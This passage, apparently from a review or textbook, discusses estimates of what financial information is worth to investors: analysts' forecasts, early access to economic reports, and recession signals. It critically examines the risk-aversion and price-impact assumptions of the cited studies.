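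| b | Buying price, no price impact | Buying price, with price impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.3 | 49.0 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 144 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 182 |
| 0 (risk-neutral) | Infinite | 188 |

Price impact matters most to the least risk-averse investors, because they place the largest orders. It also limits the value of perfect information, which is 89.6 for the investor with b = 0.01.

The investor in this example trades only once. *Liquidity and the strategic value of information* (Kadan and Manela, 2025) builds on Kyle's result that a single informed trader who can trade gradually gains the variance of the asset's value divided by its price impact. This is four times what a risk-neutral trader would gain from one order at the same price impact. A third of the extra gain comes from not paying the final price on every unit, and the rest comes from trading against the price swings that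 noise traders cause.

### Analysts' forecasts

In *Valuing Financial Data*, Farboodi, Singal and colleagues (2025) estimate what analysts' earnings forecasts are worth to investors with different amounts of wealth. They predict the quarterly returns of five US stock portfolios from 1985 to 2019, first without the forecasts and then with them. The fall in prediction errors shows how much the forecasts reduce uncertainty. A formula similar to the CARA-normal one converts this reduction into utility, and dividing by absolute risk aversion gives a value in dollars a year.

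| Wealth | Annual value, no price impact | Annual value, with price impact |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $3,130 | $2,030 |
| $250 million | $1,063,000 | $129,000 |

The richer investor values the forecasts about 340 times as much as the poorer one at fixed prices, but only 64 times as much with price impact. The previous table shows the same pattern.

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the pattern. Farboodi and colleagues assume g = 2, so absolute risk aversion should be 2/w, but they set b to ln(w)/w, the value at which exponential and power utility give the same number, −exp(−bw) = −1/w. Because utility has no natural scale, this b changes if wealth is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. Their figures imply relative risk aversion of about 13 for the poorer investor and 19 for the richer. With b = 2/w, the same utility gain at fixed prices would be worth about $20,500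 and $10.3 million, or 4.1 per cent of wealth for both.

The size of the price impact is also doubtful. Farboodi and colleagues assume that a $1 million order moves the price by 1.5 per cent, a figure based on a company worth $1 billion. They apply this figure to every portfolio, including the S&P 500, which such an order would hardly affect. *Manela Discussion of FSVV 2022* lists constant price impact among the strong assumptions of an earlier draft. A lower figure for the large portfolios would narrow the gap between the two columns, especially for the richer investor.

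The forecasts also look more useful than they were, because the study fits its predictions and measures their errors on the same 35 years of data. An investor at the time would have had to predict returns before seeing them.

The value also depends on what investors can trade and what they already know. An investor with $500,000 would pay $1,000 a year for the forecasts if they traded only the S&P 500 portfolio, and nothing if they traded only small companies. When investors' trades move prices and they can trade all five portfolios, the forecasts are worth $2,720 to an investor with little other data and $1,510 to one who already has several economic indicators. But an investor who has only an index of market sentiment would pay $3,740, which suggests that some data make other data more useful. The standard errors are $700 to $860, so these comparisons are rough.

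### Economic news

Kadan and Manela (2019), in *Estimating the Value of Information*, ask what an investor would pay to see an economic report before anyone else. They use the prices of S&P 500 options to estimate the probability of each range of returns over the next month, first at the close of trading before a report and again at the close on the day it appears. They then calculate how much an investor would gain by trading at the old prices with the new probabilities. This is close to the market with a claim on every state, except that the beliefs and prices come from data.

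The next table gives estimates from Kadan and Manela's (2018) slides of the same title. All figures are percentages of wealth for a single report and a CRRA investor. In the last column, everyone sees the report early, so prices adjust before the investor can trade.

| Report | Private, g = 1 | Private, g = 10 | Public, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.565 | 0.061 | 0.032 |
| Jobless claims | 0.445 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
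| Consumer comfort | 0.417 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| GDP | 0.364 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Federal Reserve decision | 0.341 | 0.037 | 0.068 |

The private values at g = 1 are 9 to 12 times those at g = 10. This agrees with the theory, in which the value of a weak signal is roughly proportional to 1/g. But this is not evidence of how people behave, because Kadan and Manela chose the values of g themselves.

These estimates probably overstate the reports' value, because the probabilities change over a whole day for many reasons besides the report. With g = 10 and the slightly different preferences that Kadan and Manela use as their benchmark, the average value for all days in the sample is 0.043 per cent of wealth. The estimate for employment reports is higher, at 0.054 per cent, but the estimate for GDP reports is lower, at 0.034 per cent.

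For a Bayesian with log utility, the value of a signal depends on the expected fall in entropy, which cannot be negative. In estimates from option prices, this fall accounts for most of the value of employment reports. For jobless claims, though, average entropy rises slightly after the report, and all of the estimated value arises because the probabilities after the report do not average to those before it. Either investors do not update by Bayes' rule or, perhaps more likely, option prices do not accurately reflect their beliefs.

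Manela (2018), in *New Olin research*, expresses the benchmark result in dollars. One private look at the employment report is worth about $5 to an investor with $10,000, and seeing every monthly report early is worth about $2,300. If the news is public, these figures fall to 20 cents and $94. Manela scales the 20 cents up to all US household wealth and gets $2 billion for one early public release. This total is doubtful because the model assumes an investor too small to affect prices, whereas households cannot all rearrange their portfolios at the same prices.

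A private subscription can be worth 23 per cent of one investor's wealth, while all the information in the stock market is worth only 0.04 per cent of market value a year. The first figure applies to an investor who can trade as much as they like at prices that have not yet adjusted. If many people had the same subscription, their orders would move those prices.

### Paying to know sooner

Under expected utility, information that cannot change a decision has no value. Yet people may want to know something sooner just because they dislike waiting in uncertainty. Kadan and Manela allow for this by using Epstein-Zin preferences, which separate risk aversion from the willingness to move consumption between dates, whereas under CRRA utility g determines both.

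Under Kadan and Manela's benchmark preferences, an investor prefers uncertainty to be resolved early. To measure the value of early resolution alone, Kadan and Manela let the investor see the reports but not change saving or investment. For a single report, this value rounds to zero at three decimal places. For the monthly employment report, it is less than a thousandth of the value of the whole subscription. Almost all the value therefore comes from better decisions, as expected utility assumes.

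Departing from CRRA still changes the value of a long subscription. At g = 10, early access to every employment report is worth 12 per cent of wealth under CRRA and 23 per cent under the benchmark preferences. The benchmark investor values access more because they are more willing to postpone consumption, and so can make more use of good investment opportunities.

Ai, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying preference for early resolution from asset prices*, test directly whether investors prefer uncertainty to be resolved early. They find support for this preference in how option prices behave before Federal Reserve announcements. The two results are compatible, since investors can prefer early resolution and still pay almost nothing for it when one report resolves so little of the uncertainty about their future.

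### A calibration for ordinary households

Cabrales and colleagues use their normalised value to estimate what people in rich countries would pay for a signal about whether a recession is coming. They take values of g between 1 and 10 from survey research. Median wealth ranges from about $20,000 in Sweden to $120,000 in Italy, and the wealth of the top tenth ranges from $360,000 in Italy to $1.81 million in Germany. The highest risk aversion they allow is 0.0005 per dollar, which corresponds to g = 10 and wealth of $20,000.

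Their lowest figure is 0.0000018 per dollar, which corresponds to wealth of about $555,000 at g = 1. The German figure of $1.81 million would give 0.00000055, so the published upper limits on price seem too low by a factor of about three. The table gives both versions for a recession with a 50% probability.

| Accuracy of the signal | Everyone buys below | Nobody buys above (published) | Nobody buys above (with $1.81 million) |
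|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $41 | $11,200 | $36,900 |
| 80% | $446 | $123,000 | $404,000 |
| 95% | $1,660 | $457,000 | $1.5 million |

Cabrales and colleagues compare their range with Australian prices for financial advice, which run from $200 to $700 for simple advice and from $2,000 to $4,000 for comprehensive advice. They think the prices fit the range well, but its published upper limit is 275 times the lower one, so almost any price would fit. The calculation also assumes that households can bet any amount on a recession at fair odds. Few households can do this, so most would pay less.

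### What people actually do

Management fees are the only actual payments in this evidence. They are much higher than the theory predicts, although clients may not know how little information they are buying.

How often people look for news is another sign of their demand for information. *Demand for Information, Uncertainty, and the Response of U.S. Treasury Securities to News* counts clicks on links to news about interest rates and finds that they rise with measures of uncertainty about rates. The CARA-normal formula predicts this, because a signal of given precision is worth more when prior precision is low. Clicking is almost free, however, so click counts give little evidence of how much people would pay for information or how that price depends on risk aversion.

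A laboratory experiment can measure a person's buying price and their risk aversion, but small stakes make it a weak test of CARA or CRRA utility over total wealth. If each unit in the earlier investment is $10, the investor has a nine-in-ten chance of gaining $90 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10. A risk-neutral person would pay up to $1.00 to learn the outcome beforehand. Someone with $100,000 should pay up to $1.00 at g = 2 and $1.01 at g = 10. If cautious participants paid noticeably more than bold ones, they would have to be judging the $10 loss by itself instead of as a tiny part of their wealth.
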